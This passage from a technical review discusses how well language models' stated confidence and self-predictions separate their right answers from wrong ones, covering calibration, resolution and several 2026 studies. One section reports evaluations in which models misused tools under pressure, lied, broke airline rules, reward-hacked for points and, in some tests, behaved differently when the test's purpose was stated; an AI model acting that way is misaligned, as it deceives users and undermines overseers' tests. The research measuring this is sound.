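Q's table is compatible with very different ceilings. If the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the ceiling is the full 0.650, and Q has achieved 15% of it. But suppose the model complies on 60% of runs, refuses on 24% and asks on 16% in each of the 50 scenarios where Q predicts "comply", and that the scenarios within each of the other groups also share the same rates. The ceiling is then 0.095, and Q has reached it. No predictor could expect more than 60 hits in that case, so a lambda and skill of 0.31 are also the best possible.

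In that second case, Q has complete information about the model's behavior but still gets an AUROC on hits of 0.5, because every scenario is equally hard to predict. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model lacks self-knowledge.

One run per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but two can. The chance that two independent runs on the same prompt give the same category is the average of $\sum_c \pi_c^2$, so

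$$\sum_c \operatorname{Var}(\pi_c) = P(\text{two runs agree}) - \sum_c \bar{y}_c^2$$

If repeated runs agree 80% of the time in the 100 scenarios, the ceiling is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and Q's resolution is 21% of it. Without this percentage, a comparison between two models may only show that one behaves more randomly.

The choice of prompts also changes the ceiling on resolution. If a test contains only borderline requests that the model refuses on about half of its runs, the true refusal probabilities barely vary, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would show almost no resolution. Adding some plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests raises the ceiling, but it also lets a model score well by recognizing the obvious cases.

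Some evaluators reduce the randomness by predicting the majority outcome of several runs instead of the outcome of a single run. For yes-or-no questions about whether a prompt edit changes the answer, Zeng and colleagues sample several completions of each version and compare the most common results. This raises the highest achievable score when the model has a clear tendency. When the model's outcomes are more evenly split, the label is still partly random. For example, if a model refuses a request on 60% of runs, the majority of five runs will be non-refusals about 32% of the time.

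## Evidence from models' confidence that their answers are correct

Evaluators need to worry about the base-rate predictor only if real models come close to it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but this left open how well current models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Several studies from 2026 measure both calibration and this separation. Models without special training tend to state high confidence on almost every question. This makes them badly calibrated on hard questions, though their confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Models come closest to the base-rate predictor after their calibration has been improved, either by recalibrating their confidence numbers or by training the model on those numbers.

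### Three confidence signals on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered comparison of three confidence signals. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. That makes 30 combinations of model and question set, which they call cells. The signals were:

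- **Verbal confidence.** The model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and each label stood for a fixed probability.
- **An internal probe.** A linear classifier read the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before any answer, and predicted whether sampled answers would disagree.
- **Sampling agreement.** The model answered ten times at temperature 0.8, and the signal was how far the answers agreed.

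All three signals exist for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28.15% correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement gets a better Brier score than verbal confidence because its resolution is better by 0.032 and its reliability is worse by only 0.006. Anyone choosing by ECE would pick verbal confidence, which has about half the calibration error of sampling agreement but also half the resolution.

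The uncertainty term at this base rate is 0.202. Verbal confidence therefore accounts for 16% of the uncertainty, the probe for 25% and sampling agreement for 31%. All three beat the base-rate predictor, so even verbal confidence has some value here. Unpredictable answers can't explain its low resolution, because sampling agreement accounts for about twice as much of the uncertainty on the same questions, though it takes about ten times as much computation.

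Ghosh and colleagues preregistered a prediction that sampling agreement would have the best ECE and verbal confidence the worst. The prediction failed, because the three ECE values on all available test questions were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to distinguish. The comparison on 842 matched questions comes from an analysis they designed after seeing the first results, and they give no confidence intervals for its resolution figures.

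### What recalibration does to a weak signal

Ghosh and colleagues computed the ECE of 0.037 after recalibrating the signal separately in each cell, so it doesn't describe the confidence that the models expressed. In the same study, a different prompt asked the models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 unprocessed responses were 90 or higher.

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the observed frequency of correct answers at that confidence. If the signal is weak, these frequencies are all close to the base rate. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on 90 questions and gets 27 right, and gives 50% confidence on another 10 and gets 1 right. Recalibration changes 95% to 30% and 50% to 10%, which reduces the ECE from 0.625 to zero. The resolution stays at 0.0036, less than 2% of the uncertainty. For 90 of the 100 questions, the new confidence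 is two percentage points above the base rate of 28%.

With a straight-line recalibration, the pull toward the base rate has a simple formula. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between stated confidence and correctness. The line that minimizes the squared error is

$$q = \bar{y} + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_F}\,(p-\mu_F)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the base rate, $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ are the mean and standard deviation of the stated confidences, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The recalibrated confidences $q$ have a standard deviation of $\rho\,\sigma_Y$, however widely the original ones varied. At a base rate of 28%, $\sigma_Y$ is 0.45. A signal with a correlation of 0.5 keeps a spread of 22 percentage points, while one with a correlation of 0.1 keeps only 4.5.

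Recalibrating a weak signal moves its confidences close to the model's average accuracy. This is correct, because more widely spread confidences would exaggerate how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. But recalibration on enough data gives almost any signal a low expected calibration error (ECE), so ECE then mostly measures how well the recalibration worked.

In the Qwen2.5 data, recalibrated verbal confidence never exceeded 50% in 9 of the 10 cells, so a user who acts only on answers more likely right than wrong would act on none of the answers in those cells. Recalibration also added the model's accuracy in each cell to the signal, which is information the model didn't supply. The rank correlation between verbal confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty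 between cells. Part of the resolution of 0.032 probably comes from the same differences, since pooling across tasks generally has this effect. If sampling agreement benefited equally, its lead within individual cells is larger than two to one.

Verbal confidence from these models also changed with the wording of the request. The 0–100 numbers and the five labels had a rank correlation of 0.13, far below the study's preset minimum of 0.60. A third prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for skipping the question. Under these rules, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds, but the models skipped 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

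It is uncertain how far these results extend to other models, because the models tested are small and come from one family that newer models have long since surpassed. The matched questions cover only 10 of the 30 cells, and each cell has only 100 test questions. The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no instruction training, used essentially two of the five labels, so Ghosh and colleagues excluded its verbal confidence.

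### Training with a Brier reward

Recalibration changes the numbers after the model has stated them. Developers can also train the model to state better ones, and a proper scoring rule seems the obvious reward. In a method called RLCR, the model solves a problem and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence costs 0.81.

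Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR and several related methods. For the three methods they tracked through training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, and AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models' stated confidence came closer to their accuracy on average, but they became slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

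The final test results don't entirely fit this account. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR model has an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the model before training. The choice of training questions may explain the discrepancy. Training keeps only questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, which removes the consistently easy and consistently hopeless questions that are simplest to sort by confidence. If Wang and colleagues computed their training curves on the remaining questions, AUROC could fall there and still rise on complete benchmarks. There is therefore strong evidence that RLCR reduces calibration error, but its failure to improve sorting shows up only in the training curves, not in the finished model.

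The finished model's confidence still varies too little with difficulty. The model gets 91% of answers right on the benchmark MATH-500 and 52% on the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence is only about 10 percentage points lower on MinervaMath.

### Why rarely used confidence values stay rare

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the confidence values that the model gives before training. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B and two other models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so it can teach the model only about confidence values that the model produces.

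To make this precise, they treat the stated confidence as a choice from a list of values. In a given context, the model states $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and its answer is right with probability $p$. The expected Brier reward for stating $c_i$ is

$$u_i = -\bigl[p(1-p)+(c_i-p)^2\bigr]$$

Let $J$ be the average of $u_i$ over everything the model might state. The model sets each $\pi_i$ through an internal score $\eta_i$, and training changes the scores in proportion to the gradient

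$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

The term in parentheses is the advantage of $c_i$ over the average choice. Because this advantage is multiplied by $\pi_i$, even a large one has little effect if the model rarely states $c_i$. If one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the absolute gradients for all the values add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" with probability 0.98 and "30%" with probability 0.02. Saying "30%" gets 0.42 more reward than saying "95%", but the gradient toward saying it is only 0.008. If the model said each half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, thirteen times as large. Training also samples only eight attempts per question, and when the probability of "30%" is 0.02, about 85% of these groups would not contain it.

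The argument shows only that learning is slow, and with enough training the model would still find the better value. It also treats each context separately, whereas a network shares its parameters across all of them. The training statistics are at least consistent with the argument, because the models stated fewer than 5.3 different values on average in eight attempts, and the number stayed low throughout training.

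### How a proper reward can lead to an average

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest probabilities get the best expected score, but not that training will reach them. Much of the possible improvement requires no knowledge of individual questions. If the model in the earlier example, which answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, starts out stating 95% for all of them, its Brier score is 0.2725. Stating 70% for all of them lowers the score to 0.21, and sorting the questions as well as predictor B does would lower it further to 0.15. The uniform shift therefore achieves about half of the improvement.

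The shift in average confidence is also easier to learn than the sorting. Lower confidence increases reward on average across the training set, so updates from different questions mostly push confidence down. Sorting requires the model to lower its confidence on some questions and keep it high on others, so it has to try low values on the right questions. A model that mostly states 80%, 90% and 95% can lower its average by choosing 80% more often, without ever stating 20% on a question it has almost no chance of answering correctly. Once the average is right, the model can increase its reward further only by sorting.

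The selection of training questions may add to the problem. Removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves ones with more similar success rates, so giving the same confidence every time scores closer to the best possible prediction for each question.

### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose an extra stage of training, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question from the original model and replace the confidence in each with a target,

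$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q+\tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 answers that are right and $z$ says whether this particular answer is right. On a question with a 90% success rate, right answers get a target of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.45. Averaged over all 50 answers, the targets equal the success rate.

They then choose the same number of training examples for every target value, 349 for each of 100 values, so that the model practices the whole range. For wrong answers, they train the model only on the confidence it should state, not on the reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to imitate that reasoning.

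| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Brier, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | Brier, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

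The combination is best on every measure. CalibSFT also improved the average ECE, Brier score and AUROC of the four other reinforcement learning methods. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the methods with three random seeds, and the results were stable. On the non-mathematical tasks, though, CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence better calibrated but less informative, cutting ECE almost in half while lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

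Models that stated a wider range of confidence values were not much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On the non-mathematical tasks, CalibSFT raised the effective number of values that RLCR models used from 7 to 73, but it raised AUROC by only two percentage points. A version of CalibSFT without equal numbers of examples per target used an effective 3 values instead of 30, yet it had a slightly higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.80) and a slightly better Brier score. Practicing many values may help a model explore during later training, but it doesn't by itself make the model's confidence more informative.

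The combined method also does not always beat the base-rate predictor. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions, the model gets 24% right, so the base-rate predictor would score 0.181. The model trained with both stages scores worse, at 0.264, because it is still far too confident. Like predictor D, it sorts answers well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but misstates the probabilities.

### Low calibration error on easy questions

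In these results, the model trained with DCPO, another of the reinforcement learning methods, behaves most like a base-rate predictor. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, it answers 83% of the questions correctly and has an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC is 0.59. Its Brier score is 0.1325, compared with 0.138 for always stating the base rate, so it removes only 4% of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues explain that the model's confidence clusters around its accuracy on the task.

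Starting DCPO from CalibSFT raises AUROC on DROP to 0.76, but it also raises ECE to 0.136 and worsens the Brier score to 0.165. Like predictor D, this model could be more useful, but only to someone who can recalibrate it from a record of past answers.

A model can be well calibrated on a benchmark with little resolution even without special training. The original Qwen3-8B has an ECE of 0.034 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic where it gets 94% right, and 0.477 on MinervaMath, where it gets 48% right. It states high confidence on both, which matches its accuracy only on GSM8K. Its Brier score on GSM8K is less than 3% better than the base-rate predictor's. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would report excellent calibration for a model that is badly overconfident almost everywhere else.

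### Confidence before and after answering

Results for larger and newer models are more mixed. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted each question, and again in a separate query that showed them their answer. Kale used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
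|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The AUROC values have margins of error between 0.05 and 0.09, so the small differences may be due to chance. Several of the large differences show that ECE is a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Before the models attempted the mathematics problems, Claude's ECE was half of GPT-5.4's, but only GPT-5.4's confidence could separate the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. On the logic puzzles, seeing its own answer reduced GPT-5.4's ECE by 0.20 but left its AUROC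 almost unchanged. The four results with the highest ECE have an average AUROC of 0.72, and the four with the lowest ECE average 0.66.

The table also contains the best evidence that stated confidence can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. After Claude answers a mathematics problem, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.79 and a fairly low ECE. Neither model behaves like a base-rate predictor on mathematics after answering. However, Kale limited outputs to 450 tokens. If this cut off some long solutions, the model could have recognized those failures just by seeing that the answer was incomplete.

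Models are much worse at telling which questions they will get right when they know little about the topic. Kale had native speakers write 201 questions in Marathi about local events in India. Both models' confidence before answering had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56 and ECEs around 0.4. Translating the English benchmarks into Marathi changed ECE far less, so the language was probably not the main cause of the high ECEs, although the translated and local questions also differ in other ways.

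The results table doesn't include accuracies, so we can't compare the models' Brier scores, such as 0.114 for Claude on trivia after answering, with those of the base-rate predictor.

### Other ratings and token probabilities

*Beyond Confidence* decomposes the Brier scores of self-assessments from 12 models on 38 tasks. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a high calibration error, because most models were overconfident. Averaged across models, effort ratings had the highest resolution and the lowest calibration error of the seven types of rating, so their wider spread carried information about whether the answers were correct.

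The study also had models rate how pleasant a task was. These ratings had a low calibration error only because they stayed close to the mean, and they predicted failure poorly. A comparison by calibration error alone could therefore rank pleasantness above confidence, even though pleasantness is of little use for deciding which answers to check. All these calibration errors depend partly on how the study converted 1-to-10 ratings into probabilities.

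The AUROCs are further counter-evidence. On a subset of the tasks, ratings of ability reached 0.89 for both a GPT model and Claude, and a more elaborate confidence prompt did about as well for the GPT model. Some of that sorting may only separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it could still be quite useful in a system that has to handle whatever users send.

Models may also contain more information about whether their answers are correct than their stated confidence conveys. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal confidence with the probability that four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, assigned to their chosen options on multiple-choice questions. Verbal confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when the models would decline to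 answer, even after accounting for token probability. The models' internal activations contained more information about confidence than either measure. As in the Qwen2.5 study, stated confidence has low resolution because it loses information that exists elsewhere in the model.

### Information about the question or about the model

A model's confidence could separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones without reflecting anything specific to that model. Hard questions are hard for most models, so a general sense of difficulty is enough. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by asking 20 models a yes-or-no question about whether they could answer each question from six benchmarks.

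They define "calibration" as whether a model's confidence ranks its successes above its failures, which most other papers call discrimination. The base-rate predictor has no calibration by that definition, although it is perfectly calibrated by the usual one. Their result that calibration between models is close to zero is therefore about ranking, not about whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

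The paper's main test takes pairs of models in which one predicts it can answer a question and the other predicts it can't, and checks whether the first does better. The result is a rank correlation, where 0 means that differences in confidence give no information about differences in performance. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one.

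The exception was another mathematics benchmark, with an average of 0.072. Most of that came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their answer on the attempt. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since they want to measure what a model can predict without doing the task. The difference may not matter to a user, because the resulting confidence is still informative. This fits Kale's finding that Claude could sort its correct mathematics answers from its incorrect ones only after it had produced them.

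In a second test, they asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as a graded confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, this predicted the model's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average yes-or-no judgment of all the models reached 0.75. In six of the seven cases, the group average predicted a model's correctness better than the model's own confidence did, and in the seventh the two were practically equal. This supports the concern of Kadavath and colleagues that a model might only be learning how hard a question is in general.

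The yes-or-no format may hide some self-knowledge, because two models can both say "yes" with very different degrees of confidence. Results on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, suggest that the format loses information. A Gemini model's repeated yes-or-no judgments had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as hedging words, reached 0.79.

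Confidence based on a question's general difficulty works as well as real self-knowledge would for someone who uses a single model and wants to know which answers to check. But it fails when a system has to choose between models. If the same questions are hard for all the models, and the models differ mainly in how readily they answer "yes" when asked whether they are correct, sending each question to the most confident model favors the one that most readily answers "yes" rather than the one most likely to be right.

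## Evidence from models' predictions of their own behavior

A model may predict its own behavior well only because it knows how AI models usually behave, just as its confidence may only reflect how hard a question is in general. Studies of behavior can test this by asking a different model to make the same predictions. Most of these studies also use a baseline or metric that gives no credit for constant predictions, so their results show whether self-predictions have any resolution.

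### Training models to predict their own answers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as the answer's second character. They then compared the model's accuracy with the mode baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. They count self-prediction as a failure if its accuracy doesn't exceed this baseline.

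Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six datasets and asked it about the same properties of its behavior on six others. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of the improvement may come from answering more questions, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and refusals counted as wrong answers. After training, GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its output.

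### A calibration curve that a base-rate predictor fails

The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no information about probabilities. Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models could predict probabilities anyway by sampling answers and self-predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time.

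Mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities. On a task about sequences of animals, training Llama 70B to predict its own behavior reduced its MAD from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A different model trained on the same examples had a MAD of 21.3 points.

An ordinary reliability diagram groups cases by the probability the model stated. Binder and colleagues' appendix describes the reverse procedure, which groups cases by how often the behavior occurred and compares this frequency with the average predicted probability in each group.

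A base-rate predictor's measured calibration can depend heavily on whether cases are grouped by stated or actual probability. Suppose a model's answer has "a" as its second character 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The base-rate prediction is 50% for every prompt. Grouping by stated probability puts all the cases in one group, where 50% is exactly right. Grouping by actual probability produces two groups, and the prediction is off by 40 points in each. A base-rate predictor passes this second test only if the probability of the behavior hardly varies between prompts.

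With many possible letters, the base-rate predictor's curve doesn't have to be flat, because the predictor gives common letters a higher probability than rare ones. But the curve can't rise above the base rate of the most common letter, even on prompts where the model almost always produces that letter.

The slope of the curve has a simple meaning. For a single behavior, let $\pi$ be its actual probability on a prompt and $p$ the predicted one. If the predictions are calibrated, the average of $\pi$ among cases given $p$ is $p$, so the covariance of $p$ and $\pi$ equals the variance of $p$. The best straight line through the cases, with $\pi$ on the horizontal axis, then has the slope

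$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,\pi)}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)}$$

which is resolution divided by the highest resolution attainable. The slope is 0 for the base-rate predictor and 1 for a predictor that knows every probability exactly. What Binder and colleagues call calibration is therefore a test of calibration and resolution together.

The test can miss errors that cancel out within a group. If a behavior has a 50% chance on every prompt in a group, and the model predicts 10% for half of the prompts and 90% for the rest, the average prediction is 50% and the gap is zero. An ordinary reliability diagram would show this error. Chance also affects the grouping, since a frequency based on 20 samples has a standard error of up to 11 points. Even a perfect self-predictor would therefore have a MAD somewhat above zero.

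The size of the improvement also depends on the property being predicted. Llama had a clear advantage over the other model in predicting its first word and second character, but not in predicting whether its choice would match an ethical stance or fall within a given set of options.

### Skill over a dummy predictor

Zeng and colleagues published a broader benchmark in August 2026, in which they tested 18 models on nine tasks. The tasks include predicting whether an edit to the prompt will change the model's answer, which part of a prompt affects the answer most, and how often a feature such as a built-in function will appear in the model's code.

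In one example, the prompt is an arithmetic problem about two people's combined weight, and the edit adds a note that contradicts the arithmetic by one pound. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to fit the note in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. All three models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. The benchmark compares each model's most common answer before and after the edit, so only Claude's prediction was correct.

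Skill on this benchmark is the raw score minus the score of the dummy predictor, which uses only the overall distribution of the model's behavior. A model that scores 0.95 by always predicting "no flip" has no skill, because the dummy predictor also scores 0.95. A model whose answers flip half the time, and which predicts 70% of cases correctly, has a lower raw score of 0.70 but a skill of 0.20.

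The raw scores of frontier models look high. The table gives averages over six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, next to the dummy's minimum scores, which follow from the scoring rules. The dummy gets at least half of yes-or-no questions right and at least a third of three-way choices. When the answer is a rate, the score is 1 minus the squared error. A predictor that always says 50% is off by at most 0.5, so it scores at least 0.75. The dummy, which states the average rate, does at least as well.

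| Question to the model | Average raw score | Lowest possible dummy score | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | 0.756 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | 0.922 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Which of three parts of the prompt matters most? | 0.812 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | 0.789 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| How often will this feature appear in your output? | 0.767 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

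A raw score of 0.767 for predicting features therefore means almost no skill. True skill may be well below these limits, because the dummy scores higher when one outcome is much more common than the others. Some smaller and mid-tier models showed more skill than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill over all nine tasks, at +0.147. The scoring rules limit skill to 0.25 on the four tasks with rates, 0.5 on the yes-or-no task and 0.67 on the two three-way choices. Even if a perfect model got the full 1 on both free-text tasks, its average would be at most 0.54. DeepSeek's result is thus at least 27% of what was possible, though Zeng and colleagues describe it as far from the ceiling of +1, which no model could reach.

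However, the average includes two free-text tasks. In one, the model predicts its full output, and in the other, it writes an edit that would change its answer. The dummy scores zero on both, so a model's entire raw score counts as skill. A model with a raw score of 0.66 on both tasks and no skill on the other seven would also average +0.147. Positive average skill is therefore weaker evidence of resolution than positive skill on a yes-or-no or rate task.

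### What training changed

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three open models on self-prediction questions built from about 100 other datasets. The reward was the raw score plus a bonus for following the answer format. They balanced the outcomes, which limited the raw score a model could get by always giving the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B's training data for predicting flips, 42.5% of the correct answers were one category and 57.5% the other, so a constant answer would be right at most 57.5% of the time.

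Training on all the tasks together improved the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets they hadn't seen. The method also worked on Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters. Training on a single task often improved performance on others, but unevenly. Training only on long conversations, where the model had to predict how a judge would score its later behavior, helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen3-8B worse on the main benchmark. Some of the gains may come from better formatting, because the benchmark gives unreadable answers the worst possible score.

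Training a model to predict itself can also change the behavior it is predicting. Zeng and colleagues mostly took the correct answers from the model before training, and recomputing them during training made no significant difference. The problem was larger when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The behavior changed, so the new self-predictions partly described what the models had done before training. Training might also make behavior simpler and therefore easier to predict, but Binder and colleagues' results held when they adjusted their test samples so that behavior was equally varied before and after training.

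### Predicting which situations are risky

Blandfort and Pawar's September 2026 study is closest to what developers would want from self-predictions. It covers nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, demographic bias, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules at a customer's request. It tests six small or mid-sized models, as well as three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 model entries.

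Each evaluation has between 7 and 33 test conditions, such as exam subjects or types of scenario. Blandfort and Pawar report the correlation between predicted and measured rates, the mean absolute error, and the average bias. A constant prediction scores zero on the correlation, and the bias is negative when predictions are too low.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Average bias |
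|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description | +0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| The model about itself, given the test items | +0.24 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the test items | +0.28 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models about themselves, given the test items | +0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
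| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

The first five sources have similar absolute errors, although their correlations range from almost zero to +0.35. Given only a description, models had a slightly lower error when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, but their answers about themselves were worse at identifying the conditions with high rates. A developer who chose a method by its error could therefore pick one that is almost no help in finding risky situations.

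Some self-predictions were constant but not calibrated. On the test of tool misuse under pressure, every model predicted a rate of 0% for every condition when given only a description. The bias was −0.42, so the models that Blandfort and Pawar could score misused tools about 42% of the time. Predicting the base rate every time would at least have got the average right.

More detail about the test could make the models' predictions less informative. In a reward-hacking test, models could earn more points by picking an answer they believed was wrong. A Gemini model predicted that it would do this 75% of the time when the question was abstract, but 0% of the time when the question stated what the test measured.

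Unlike resolution, correlation depends on direction. Some models rated themselves most resistant to pushback in the subjects where they gave in most, so their correlations were negative. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions would account for after the best straight-line recalibration, which is about 6% for a correlation of 0.24 and about 28% for 0.53.

### Noise ceilings

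Even a perfect self-predictor would not get a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance variation. If $\pi$ is the true rate in a condition and $y$ the measured rate, the correlation of a perfect predictor is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(\pi,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the measurements in the statistical sense, which is different from Murphy's reliability term. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time on average, and the evaluator asks 20 questions on each subject. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true rates also vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, half of the measured variance is noise, and a perfect predictor of the true rates would have a correlation of 0.71 with the measured rates.

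Blandfort and Pawar estimate this ceiling by simulation for every combination of model and evaluation, and exclude combinations where noise makes up more than half of the variance. When models saw the exact test items, the median correlation of their self-predictions was 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of their weak performance. Predictions based on other models' measured behavior reached 69% of the ceiling.

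They also exclude nine combinations in which the model never showed the behavior. In tests of blackmail and similar harmful acts by AI agents, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had a measured rate of 0% in every condition. A self-prediction of 0% would be exactly right there, but correlation can't reflect that accuracy. Excluding these cases is fairer than scoring them as failures, but it removes some of the safest models from the most serious tests.

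### Information about behavior and knowledge of oneself

The best predictions in the study came from averaging other models' measured behavior, without querying the model under test. High resolution therefore doesn't show that a model has privileged knowledge of itself. Suppose all models refuse most requests about weapons and almost none about cooking, but one model also refuses most medical questions. If that model correctly predicts its refusals for weapons and cooking, its predictions have resolution, but any other model could have made them. Predicting its refusals of medical questions, however, requires knowledge of this particular model.

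Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of each behavior is specific to a model. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behavior and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the specific share is

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

The model-specific share is about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, about 10% for reward hacking, and about 97% for following an airline's policy. The exam questions therefore leave little self-specific knowledge for a model to show, so finding none there is less informative than finding none on the airline test. The estimates depend on which models are compared, and they are upper limits because a model may be unable to report some of its specific behavior.

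Several comparisons suggest that the models' self-predictions are mostly generic. Rewording the test items to be about AI agents in general instead of "you" did not make the predictions worse. A model's answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). Showing a model its own measured record raised the correlation of its self-predictions to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 when it read the same records as an outside analyst, so the models had no advantage in using records of their own behavior.

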